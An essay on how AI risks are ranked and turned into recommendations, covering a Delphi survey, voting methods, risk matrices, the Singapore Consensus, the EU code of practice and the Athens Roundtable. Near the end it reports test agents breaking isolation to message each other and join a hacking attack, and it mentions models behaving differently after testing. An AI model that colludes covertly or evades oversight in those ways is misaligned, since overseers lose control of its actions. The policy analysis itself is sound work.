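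Some evidence suggests that a well-designed meeting can avoid polarisation. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues gathered a representative sample of more than 500 American voters for a long weekend, with balanced briefing papers and trained moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, compared with a control group that did not attend. Because the event combined all these features, nobody can tell which of them brought the two sides closer, and few roundtables can afford them all.

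Anonymous written rounds remove the pressure to agree with the most important person present, which is one reason Saeri and colleagues chose them for their survey. Their experts rated the 24 risks supplied by the repository, so they did not have to come up with risks themselves.

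## How a list of risks is put in order

Ranking risks requires a measure, such as expected deaths, and a rule for combining the answers of people who disagree. Participants in the Globethics dialogue declined to rank catastrophic risks. Saeri and colleagues ranked the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository and published enough detail to show which parts of the ranking come from the experts' opinions and which from the method.

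### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers in another round. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, recommendations from colleagues, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk.

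The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October they saw the distribution of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous written reasons, and could revise their own. They did the same in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. Except for one question about overall concern, experts answered only about risks they said they knew well, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

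For each risk, experts estimated how much harm it would do by September 2030, using a scale with five levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
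| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The full scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. Experts spread 100 points across the five levels, so someone who expected severe harm but feared worse could put 70 points on "severe" and 30 on "catastrophic".

They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

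### Turning probabilities into an order

The main measure in the study is expected severity, the average level of harm weighted by probability. If *p*₁ is the probability of level 1, *p*₂ the probability of level 2 and so on, then

expected severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅.

Here are two invented risks:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity |
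|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
| Risk Y | 5% | 15% | 45% | 30% | 5% | 3.15 |

The sum for X is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.90 + 1.00 + 0.75, and the sum for Y is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.35 + 1.20 + 0.25. Both equal 3.15, so the two risks have the same expected severity. But X is three times as likely to end in catastrophe, so anyone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophes would rank it first. Anyone who wants to avoid all harm that is "substantial" or worse would rank Y first, because it has an 80% chance of reaching that level, compared with 70% for X.

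Expected severity also treats the levels as equally far apart, which they aren't. If each level is assigned a loss from the middle of its financial band ($10 million for "substantial", $1 billion for "severe" and $1 trillion for "catastrophic"), the expected loss is about $150 billion for X and $50 billion for Y, and almost all of it comes from the catastrophic level. For a reader who cares about total deaths or dollars, the probability of catastrophe is therefore a more useful guide than expected severity.

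### What the experts said

Saeri and colleagues report both measures. These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
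| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the top five means very little. Three of the risks tie, and only 0.05 points separate them from the fifth. All five intervals for the probability of catastrophe also contain the range from 16.9% to 18.1%. This overlap gives little reason to prefer one order over another, though it doesn't prove that the risks are equally dangerous. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they can't show whether the whole profession is too worried or not worried enough.

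The two measures can give different results. False information has almost the same expected severity as dangerous capabilities, but little more than half the probability of catastrophe.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. They did not estimate the combined probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the same event could belong to several categories, and a world with one AI catastrophe would probably have others.

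#### The effect of mitigations

Expected severity fell for every risk under pragmatic mitigations, typically by 0.44 points, far more than the gap between the top five risks. The probability of catastrophe fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for power centralisation and 9% for AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). For competitive dynamics, it fell from about 17% to 7%.

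The order therefore depends on the scenario. With mitigations in place, five risks are still above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), while competitive dynamics is well below 10%. All 24 risks stay at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start high have more room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell further. Perhaps the experts think fairly ordinary measures could make the race between developers much less dangerous. But the researchers deliberately kept the scenario description short, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing while another imagined voluntary guidelines.

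#### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable each of seven groups is to each risk and how responsible it is for dealing with that risk. For nearly all the risks, the median vulnerability rating was 4 or 5 for AI users and for "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions. The experts gave these two groups at most moderate responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 for responsibility for nearly every risk, and 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also mostly got 4 or 5 for responsibility. The experts rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable group, usually at 2.

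One expert disagreed, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife. If the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, the expert argued, manufacturers will make blunt knives, and anyone determined to hurt people will use a club instead. Saeri and colleagues reasonably describe this sort of disagreement as a moral one that more data would not settle.

For these ratings, the study has a formal definition of consensus. At least 90% of the answers must lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% must be exactly on it. Suppose the median of 100 answers is 4, with 62 experts choosing 4, another 31 choosing 3 or 5, and the remaining seven choosing something lower. That counts as consensus. If only 55 had chosen 4 and 38 had chosen 3 or 5, it would not. (A supplement to the study gives the second threshold as 50%, in which case it would.)

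Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition of consensus accounts for some of this difference. A median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which is close to the 60% threshold, while a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to have chosen 3. However, the 90% condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, where 4 is the only neighbouring answer.

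### Votes

Few roundtables have time for probability estimates, and a show of hands is much quicker. Saeri and colleagues included a similar vote, asking all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. If the choices had been spread evenly, at most 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each.

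Some risks ranked much higher by concern than by expected severity. Overreliance on AI, the main concern of the teachers in Geneva, came 8th by concern, in the top third of the list, but 20th by severity, near the bottom. Saeri and colleagues suggest one explanation, that experts care about things the severity scale does not capture. This seems plausible, since none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is about losing skills or becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

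The result of a vote also depends on how the organisers divide up the risks. Suppose 100 people each vote for one risk, and misuse wins with 40 votes, ahead of loss of control with 35 and inequality with 25. Now suppose the organisers replace misuse with two separate risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the misuse voters split evenly between them. Loss of control wins with 35 votes, inequality comes second with 25, and cyberattacks and biological weapons get 20 each, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risks.

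This could easily have happened in the Delphi study, although letting people choose three risks reduces the problem because they can choose both halves of a risk that has been split in two. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related. If they had been a single category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had chosen both, and any share above 26.8% would have put it first.

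#### Rank totals

Another option is the Borda count, in which participants rank all the risks and each position is worth a set number of points. With three risks, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none.

To apply it to the same 100 people, we need their full rankings. Suppose the misuse voters put loss of control second, and the loss-of-control voters put misuse second. Of the 25 inequality voters, 20 put loss of control second and five put misuse second. When the organisers divide misuse in two, everyone ranks the halves next to each other. The misuse voters split evenly over which half is worse, and everyone else thinks cyberattacks are worse. With four risks, the positions are worth three, two, one and zero points.

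| Method | With misuse as one risk | With misuse divided in two |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | Misuse 40, loss of control 35, inequality 25 | Loss of control 35, inequality 25, cyberattacks 20, biological weapons 20 |
| Rank totals | Loss of control 130, misuse 120, inequality 50 | Cyberattacks 200, loss of control 185, biological weapons 140, inequality 75 |

Splitting misuse into cyberattacks and biological weapons hurt it when each person had one vote, but helped it when everyone's rankings were added up. Cyberattacks then came first because many people ranked biological weapons just below them, which pushed loss of control further down. An organiser who knew roughly what participants thought could get either result by choosing the categories and the voting method.

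Comparing the risks two at a time is more reliable in this example. The same 55 of the 100 people rank loss of control above misuse, cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it wins whether or not the organisers split misuse into those last two risks. The organisers can make these comparisons from the rankings they already have. However, pairwise comparison can leave no overall winner, because a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

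Ranking a long list is also hard. In Saeri and colleagues' pilot tests, experts found it artificial to rank anything beyond their top few. A common compromise is to have everyone rank only their top ten. In an example from *A Simpler Way to Assess Risks*, a guide for company managers, a first place earns ten points, a second place nine, and so on. If three of 15 managers rank a risk first, four second, five third, two fourth and one fifth, it scores 30 + 36 + 40 + 14 + 6 = 126 points.

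According to the guide, such rankings separate the risks much more clearly than ratings do. But ranking makes participants put one risk above another even when they think the two are equally bad. A clear gap between two totals may therefore be due more to the method than to any difference between the risks.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Participants place each risk in a cell, and colours from green to red indicate its priority. Other organisations score likelihood and impact and multiply the two, so a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3 give 12. Matrices are so common that people use them without question, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), and they are especially popular where data are scarce, which makes them an obvious choice for AI.

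NC State's *A Simpler Way to Assess Risks* (2025) observes that participants often have to score 30 to 50 risks twice each, and that the results tend to bunch in the middle of the scale. The mathematical problems with matrices are more serious. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who thinks matrices are useful, summarises the risk analyst Tony Cox's criticisms. A matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. Where likely risks do little harm and harmful risks are unlikely, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

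A simple example shows how a matrix can do worse than chance. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 50%, and harm at 50 on a scale of 100. A risk is high if it falls in the upper half of both scales, medium if it does so on only one, and low otherwise. A type of fraud with a likelihood of 70% would do 5 points of harm, so it is a medium risk, with an expected harm of 3.5. A type of cyberattack with a likelihood of 35% would do 40 points of harm. It is a low risk in the matrix, even though its expected harm is 14, four times that of the fraud.

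For both risks, likelihood and harm add up to 75. If the same is true of every risk on the list, the matrix gets every comparison between a medium risk and a low one wrong, while a coin toss would get about half of them right. Real lists are less neat, but many AI risks roughly follow this pattern of likelier risks doing less harm, with small frauds every day and disasters that may never happen.

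Talbot recommends matrices for presenting data and getting quick results in a facilitated workshop, but warns that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. Matrices do seem useful for starting a conversation. If the aim is a ranking, though, participants who can choose a cell can usually estimate a rough probability and amount of harm, and multiplying those avoids the errors that come from sorting risks into cells.

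Saeri and colleagues' scale shares one of these weaknesses, because its top level runs from a $100 billion loss to the end of humanity. Two risks can therefore have the same probability of catastrophe even though one threatens far more people. Experts can at least use the 100 points to express their uncertainty about the level, which they can't do with a single cell in a matrix.

### Ranking by deliberation

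Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a slower method. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that earlier ranking exercises had described risks in widely varying ways, which made them hard to compare, and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

In the Carnegie Mellon method, organisers first choose the risks and the attributes to compare them on, such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, and how well scientists understand the danger. Researchers describe every risk in the same format on a short summary sheet. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks by overall impression. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, which produces a second, calculated ranking. If somebody says that deaths matter most but ranks a deadly risk near the bottom, the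 second ranking shows them the inconsistency. Participants then discuss the risks and rank them as a group.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports a test in which 218 risk managers used the method to rank health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school. The overall and calculated rankings agreed fairly well, both for individuals and for groups. Different groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered. Agreement was weaker for a set of risks the researchers call high-variance. Participants were satisfied with the results.

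Later tests had similar results. Five groups of eight or nine Chinese participants ranked ten environmental hazards, according to EfD's *Risk Ranking* (2010), a policy brief from a network of environmental economists. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports that their overall and calculated rankings were consistent and that agreement grew during the exercise. The researchers saw hints of cultural differences between the Chinese and American participants, but none that substantially affected how well the method worked.

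Russell Lundberg (2013), at the American research institute RAND, applied the method to ten threats to the United States. Each had a four-page summary sheet covering 17 attributes. Participants were most concerned about pandemic influenza, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes, and least concerned about cyberattacks. They said they relied more on what they learned in the workshop than on prior knowledge, and their rankings became more similar over the course of the workshop. The participants were a convenience sample, so their ranking may not represent American opinion.

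Lundberg found evidence that the growing agreement was not just people giving in to the group, a danger at any roundtable. Participants described the workshops as open to different views, and their rankings moved towards those implied by the attributes on the sheets. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the method with a nationally representative survey and reports that deliberation led to better-informed rankings with less sign of bias.

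Comparing risks side by side seems to help. Rocks, Schubert and colleagues (2017) asked 2,065 people to assess 12 environmental risks. People's assessments differed from experts' when they considered the risks one at a time, but their rankings were similar to the experts' when they considered all 12 together. In the Delphi study, nobody had to rate the severity of all 24 risks, and a different set of experts rated each one. Everyone saw the whole list only in the question about top concerns.

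These tests show that people who follow the method are consistent and fairly satisfied, and that other groups reach much the same order, but they don't show that the order is correct. The method also depends on good summary sheets, which researchers can write for hurricanes because they have a century of records. In Lundberg's study, participants agreed least about nuclear terrorism and toxic chemical accidents, where the consequences could be enormous and the likelihood is very uncertain. The same is true of the most serious AI risks, so the method would probably work least well for them.

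Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, argue that decision-makers need a "thick description" as well as a ranking, covering where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. An AI roundtable could provide some of this with little extra work by publishing how many people put each risk in their top three and how far apart the highest and lowest ratings were.

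### Weak points of the Delphi ranking

#### The panel

The researchers could track responses to 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other participants came through networks or nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may well be more worried about it than other experts. Among participants who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only two people were from Africa.

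Of the 227 panel members who gave an employer, 156 worked for universities or other research organisations, 12 for governments and nine for frontier AI companies. The panel assigned most of the responsibility to groups that made up less than a tenth of these members. Developers and officials might have divided the responsibility differently, though that doesn't make the panel's judgement wrong.

Letting people rate only the risks they know about makes use of their expertise, but specialists may be particularly worried about their own subject and overestimate its risks. If everyone overestimated by the same amount, the probabilities would be too high but the order would still be right. Because different people rated different risks, the overestimates could vary between risks and change the order as well.

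#### The scale

In pilot tests, "catastrophic" began at a loss of $10 billion. The researchers raised this to $100 billion because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion does not fit into any level. It also shows how much the headline result depends on where that threshold is set. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

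A $100 billion loss is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and losses can reach that total without any single disaster. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Many people who read that a risk has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe probably imagine something quite different.

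The thresholds for different kinds of harm don't match either. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At that rate, a million deaths equal a loss of at least $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for the same level. A risk that mainly causes financial losses can therefore reach "catastrophic" much more easily than one that mainly kills people. This may partly explain why so many risks passed 10%. The scale also puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the catastrophic level, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that its harm might be closer to that of 100 million deaths.

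#### Whether anything can be done

The experts did not rate how easily each risk could be reduced. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 100 and another of 40, and $10 million would cut the larger risk by 2% or the smaller by 20%. Spending the money on the larger risk would prevent 2 units of harm, while spending it on the smaller would prevent 8, so the smaller risk is the better use of the money even though the larger is more serious. Lundberg makes the same point about homeland security, saying that priorities should depend on how much risk a policy removes for its cost. The two Delphi scenarios give a rough idea of how far each risk might fall, but not of how much it would cost to reduce. Other surveys rank the remedies themselves.

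#### Events since the survey

The experts gave their last answers in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A panel answering today might well give higher ratings to cyberattacks and to multi-agent risks, the category for harm from AI systems interacting with each other. It is hard to say how much higher, since some experts may have already allowed for an event like this in their answers.

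### How accurate are Delphi studies?

Researchers have compared Delphi with other ways of combining a group's opinions, using questions whose answers they could check. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed these experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Delphi groups were also more accurate than the average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two.

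This is encouraging for anyone choosing between a Delphi survey and an open discussion. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, such as the size of a population, and forecasting unprecedented events is a different task. If someone in the group knows the answer to a general-knowledge question, the others can learn from their reasons. Nobody yet knows how much harm AI will do by 2030, so further rounds may increase agreement without making the forecasts more accurate.

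The experts' probabilities may also be inaccurate. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions. They preferred specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack. They add that the panel's estimates are within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but a factor of ten is the difference between 20% and 2%. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their threshold for a catastrophe was around 800 million deaths instead of the panel's 1 million, so the gap between the figures doesn't show which group is right.

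Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, and the other six at least a 5% chance. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of risks that will cause a catastrophe, whether or not the risks are linked. That number is at least two under business as usual and about one and a half with pragmatic mitigations. If none of them has done so by then, that would be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, but it would not be conclusive, because the risks are probably linked and may mostly happen together or not at all.

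That would test the probabilities but not the order. To check whether dangerous capabilities should rank above false information, researchers would need to see how much harm each one did, including at the lower levels of the scale, where events are more common. Anyone who wants an earlier answer could ask the same experts to forecast smaller events over the next year, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, and give more weight in the next ranking to those whose forecasts prove accurate.

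## How priorities become agreed recommendations

Once a group has ranked its risks, somebody has to write down who should do what about them. The wording depends heavily on who writes it and whether anyone else can refuse to accept it. AI safety forums mostly use one of these forms:

| Form | Who writes it | Who can block wording | What a signature means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The chair or host | Nobody else | Nobody signs |
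| Unattributed readout | The organiser's staff, from notes or a transcript | Nobody else, as a rule | Nobody signs |
| Circulated draft | A few lead writers, who revise it after comments | Nobody has a formal veto, but people can leave their names off | The person took part, usually as an individual |
| Code drafted under a law | Experts whom a public authority appoints | The authority can reject the text, and companies can refuse to sign it | The company will use the code to show that it obeys the law |

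Participants have little control over a chair's summary, such as those from Bletchley, or over a readout. In December 2024 Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop for more than 20 researchers and other specialists. In their readout, the organisers name no speakers and warn at the top against treating it as "an endorsement by participants of the entire summary". The readout still contains firm recommendations, for example that AI companies should set thresholds at which they strengthen their safeguards.

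Circulating a draft gives participants more influence. The lead writers choose which comments to accept, but they want a long list of contributors, so they have a reason to drop wording that would drive people away.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singaporean government used a circulated draft for its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, in May 2026. Casper, Mindermann and five other writing coordinators started with the text from the first exchange, in April 2025, and updated it using the International AI Safety Report (a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio) and other recent attempts to set research priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and to all the participants, who came from 13 countries. They revised it over several rounds of written and in-person comments, and the final text appeared in July.

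Building on earlier reviews probably made the list more complete than a two-day discussion could have. It also gave the writers a good deal of influence, because suggesting a change to a paragraph is easier than proposing a subject the draft leaves out.

The steering committee suited a text meant for researchers in the United States and China. It included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. No member came from an AI company, but Chris Meserole came from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' association. Three organisations ran the secretariat: a Singaporean government agency, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They also supplied three committee members and five of the seven writing coordinators. Hosts often fill such roles, but this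 gave them more say over the text than the long list of contributors suggests.

Casper and Mindermann describe the result as points of "broad consensus". Unlike Saeri and colleagues in their Delphi study, they set no numerical threshold for consensus, and they don't say how many people objected to anything.

#### Research only

The Singapore text covers technical research on general-purpose AI. It excludes research on AI policy and on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This narrow scope makes agreement much easier, because a Chinese and an American researcher can both want better tests for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on who should regulate companies whose models fail them.

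The drawback of limiting recommendations to research is that some problems need other remedies. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse fairly mature. The main challenges there are getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards that users cannot easily remove. One section addresses policymakers by sorting the research priorities into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control. But a text restricted to research cannot recommend a law or a penalty, which may be the quickest way to get companies to adopt a method that already works.

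#### Areas of mutual interest

The proposed "areas of mutual interest" that rivals can share without losing much include methods of evaluating risks, standards for managing them, ways to verify that somebody is keeping a promise, and thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a company tells its rivals how much help with a cyberattack it would consider intolerable, they learn nothing about how to build a better model.

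Other cases are less clear. A technique that makes AI agents more reliable prevents accidents but also makes them easier to sell. Casper and Mindermann describe unreliability as one of the main obstacles to adoption, so a developer that solved it might well keep the solution secret.

Agreement on uncontroversial research can also make harder agreements possible later. One proposed project is hardware that would let a company or government prove it was honouring a commitment without revealing trade secrets. If it worked, others would detect cheating sooner, and restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on quick detection.

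#### Why societal resilience became a fourth pillar

The 2025 text sorts research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 text adds societal resilience, which covers monitoring AI across society, preparing for failures, and responding to them.

Casper and Mindermann explain that incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown despite efforts to prevent them. They also estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer rely on safeguards to prevent misuse, so society has to prepare for some misuse. This is a good reason to repeat the exercise, since a one-off statement in 2025 would have kept its original three headings whatever happened afterwards.

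### Drafting the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them.

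In July 2024 the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, invited people to take part in drawing up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 joined the online opening session on 30 September, and the office had already received almost 430 responses to a consultation, according to the Commission's *Kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online*. The office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts, which participants discussed in four working groups.

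The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved it in August, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

*EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the code creates no new legal obligations. Companies that sign and follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while those that don't must prove another way that they comply with the EU AI Act.

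#### How the list of systemic risks changed

*Coded for Privileged Access* gives the most detailed account of the changes. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, both critics of corporate lobbying, based their investigation on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers.

In the second draft, the chairs divided the risks into two groups. Providers had to look for and reduce the first group, systemic risks such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight. The second group, "additional risks for consideration", was optional and included risks to democracy and the environment. Large-scale illegal discrimination was still in the first group. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers they gave to EU governments to argue for making checks for it optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to the optional group, so providers had to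 check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

The final code requires signatories always to assess four risks for these models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over what counts as one.

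The timing suggests that lobbying worked, though the chairs may simply have found the argument convincing. The Act could support either list. It defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models discriminate too. But the definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, and one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages with no binding force) mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

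Copyright clauses changed in the same direction. A duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party data became a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". However, Corporate Europe Observatory chose its examples to make a case and may have left out changes that the companies disliked.

#### Complaints and replies

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Civil society groups thought the companies had far too much influence. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, those participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. Participants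 could comment during a meeting only by emoji.

Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending.

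Google and its critics may both have been right. Developers were a small minority of the participants, but they had a better chance to explain their objections to the people writing the text.

In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs replied that they were trying to be "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and needed more time for consultation. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. The Commission had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the investigation came out.

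Another complaint concerned the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One was a Microsoft partner, another belonged to a firm that works with several large model providers, and the third had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultancies prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work gives a consultant much the same influence as a rapporteur. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem even if legal.

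The chairs could have made most of these charges easy to check by publishing the main comments on each draft, with the names of the organisations that made them and the reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

#### The threat to walk away

Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. This gave both companies leverage, because a code that the largest developers ignored would have been an embarrassment. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a code would be "a joke". Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, did leave the process, but its exit hurt the drafters much less because they did not need its signature.

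The companies could bargain over how to comply, but the Act limited their leverage because they had to meet its requirements whether or not they signed. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the drafting failed.

### The Athens Roundtable

The Athens Roundtable is an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law. Its seventh edition brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, organised it in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO. Two closed afternoon sessions, one on red lines and one on serious incidents, each included people from frontier AI companies and government AI safety institutes. The organiser transcribed the discussions, removed the names, and analysed the results with a software platform.

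#### Red lines

A red line is a limit that nobody should cross, either on what an AI system may do or on what people may use it for. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a session in which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed where to draw such limits. Their proposals fall under seven headings: manipulation and children's safety; loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber capabilities; AI control of critical infrastructure; autonomous weapons and military escalation; and human rights and justice.

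Some proposals were much bolder than anything in the Singapore text. Participants discussed banning models that update their own weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) in real time, the release of systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, and hidden communication between AI systems. OpenAI's test agents did something close to such hidden communication seven months later, in the Hugging Face attack.

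The readout also lists the obstacles. Companies already use AI to improve AI, so any limit on self-improvement may look arbitrary. A model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Governments could exempt themselves on national security grounds. A universal red line on loss of control would need the United States and China to cooperate. Some participants wanted strict bans on children's access to AI, while others worried about children's rights and education.

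The Future Society had helped launch a campaign for international red lines three months before the session, and it asked participants to name risks that nobody should ever permit. The session was therefore almost certain to produce a list of red lines. It is useful evidence of which red lines experts would choose and of the obstacles to adopting them, but weaker evidence of whether experts prefer red lines to other approaches, such as making developers pay for the harm they cause.

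#### Serious incidents

The other session had 36 experts from 12 countries. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that they could not agree on what an incident is. Some wanted to count near misses, and others wanted to count only proven harm. They also disagreed about whether the term covers deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended, or job losses from rapid automation.

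The recommendations are mostly practical, and the readout sorts them by who should act. Governments should set up incident databases, protect whistleblowers, and give companies a safe harbour from competition law so that rivals can share information about accidents. Developers should hold regular emergency drills and install automatic cut-offs that halt a system when it passes a set level of risk.

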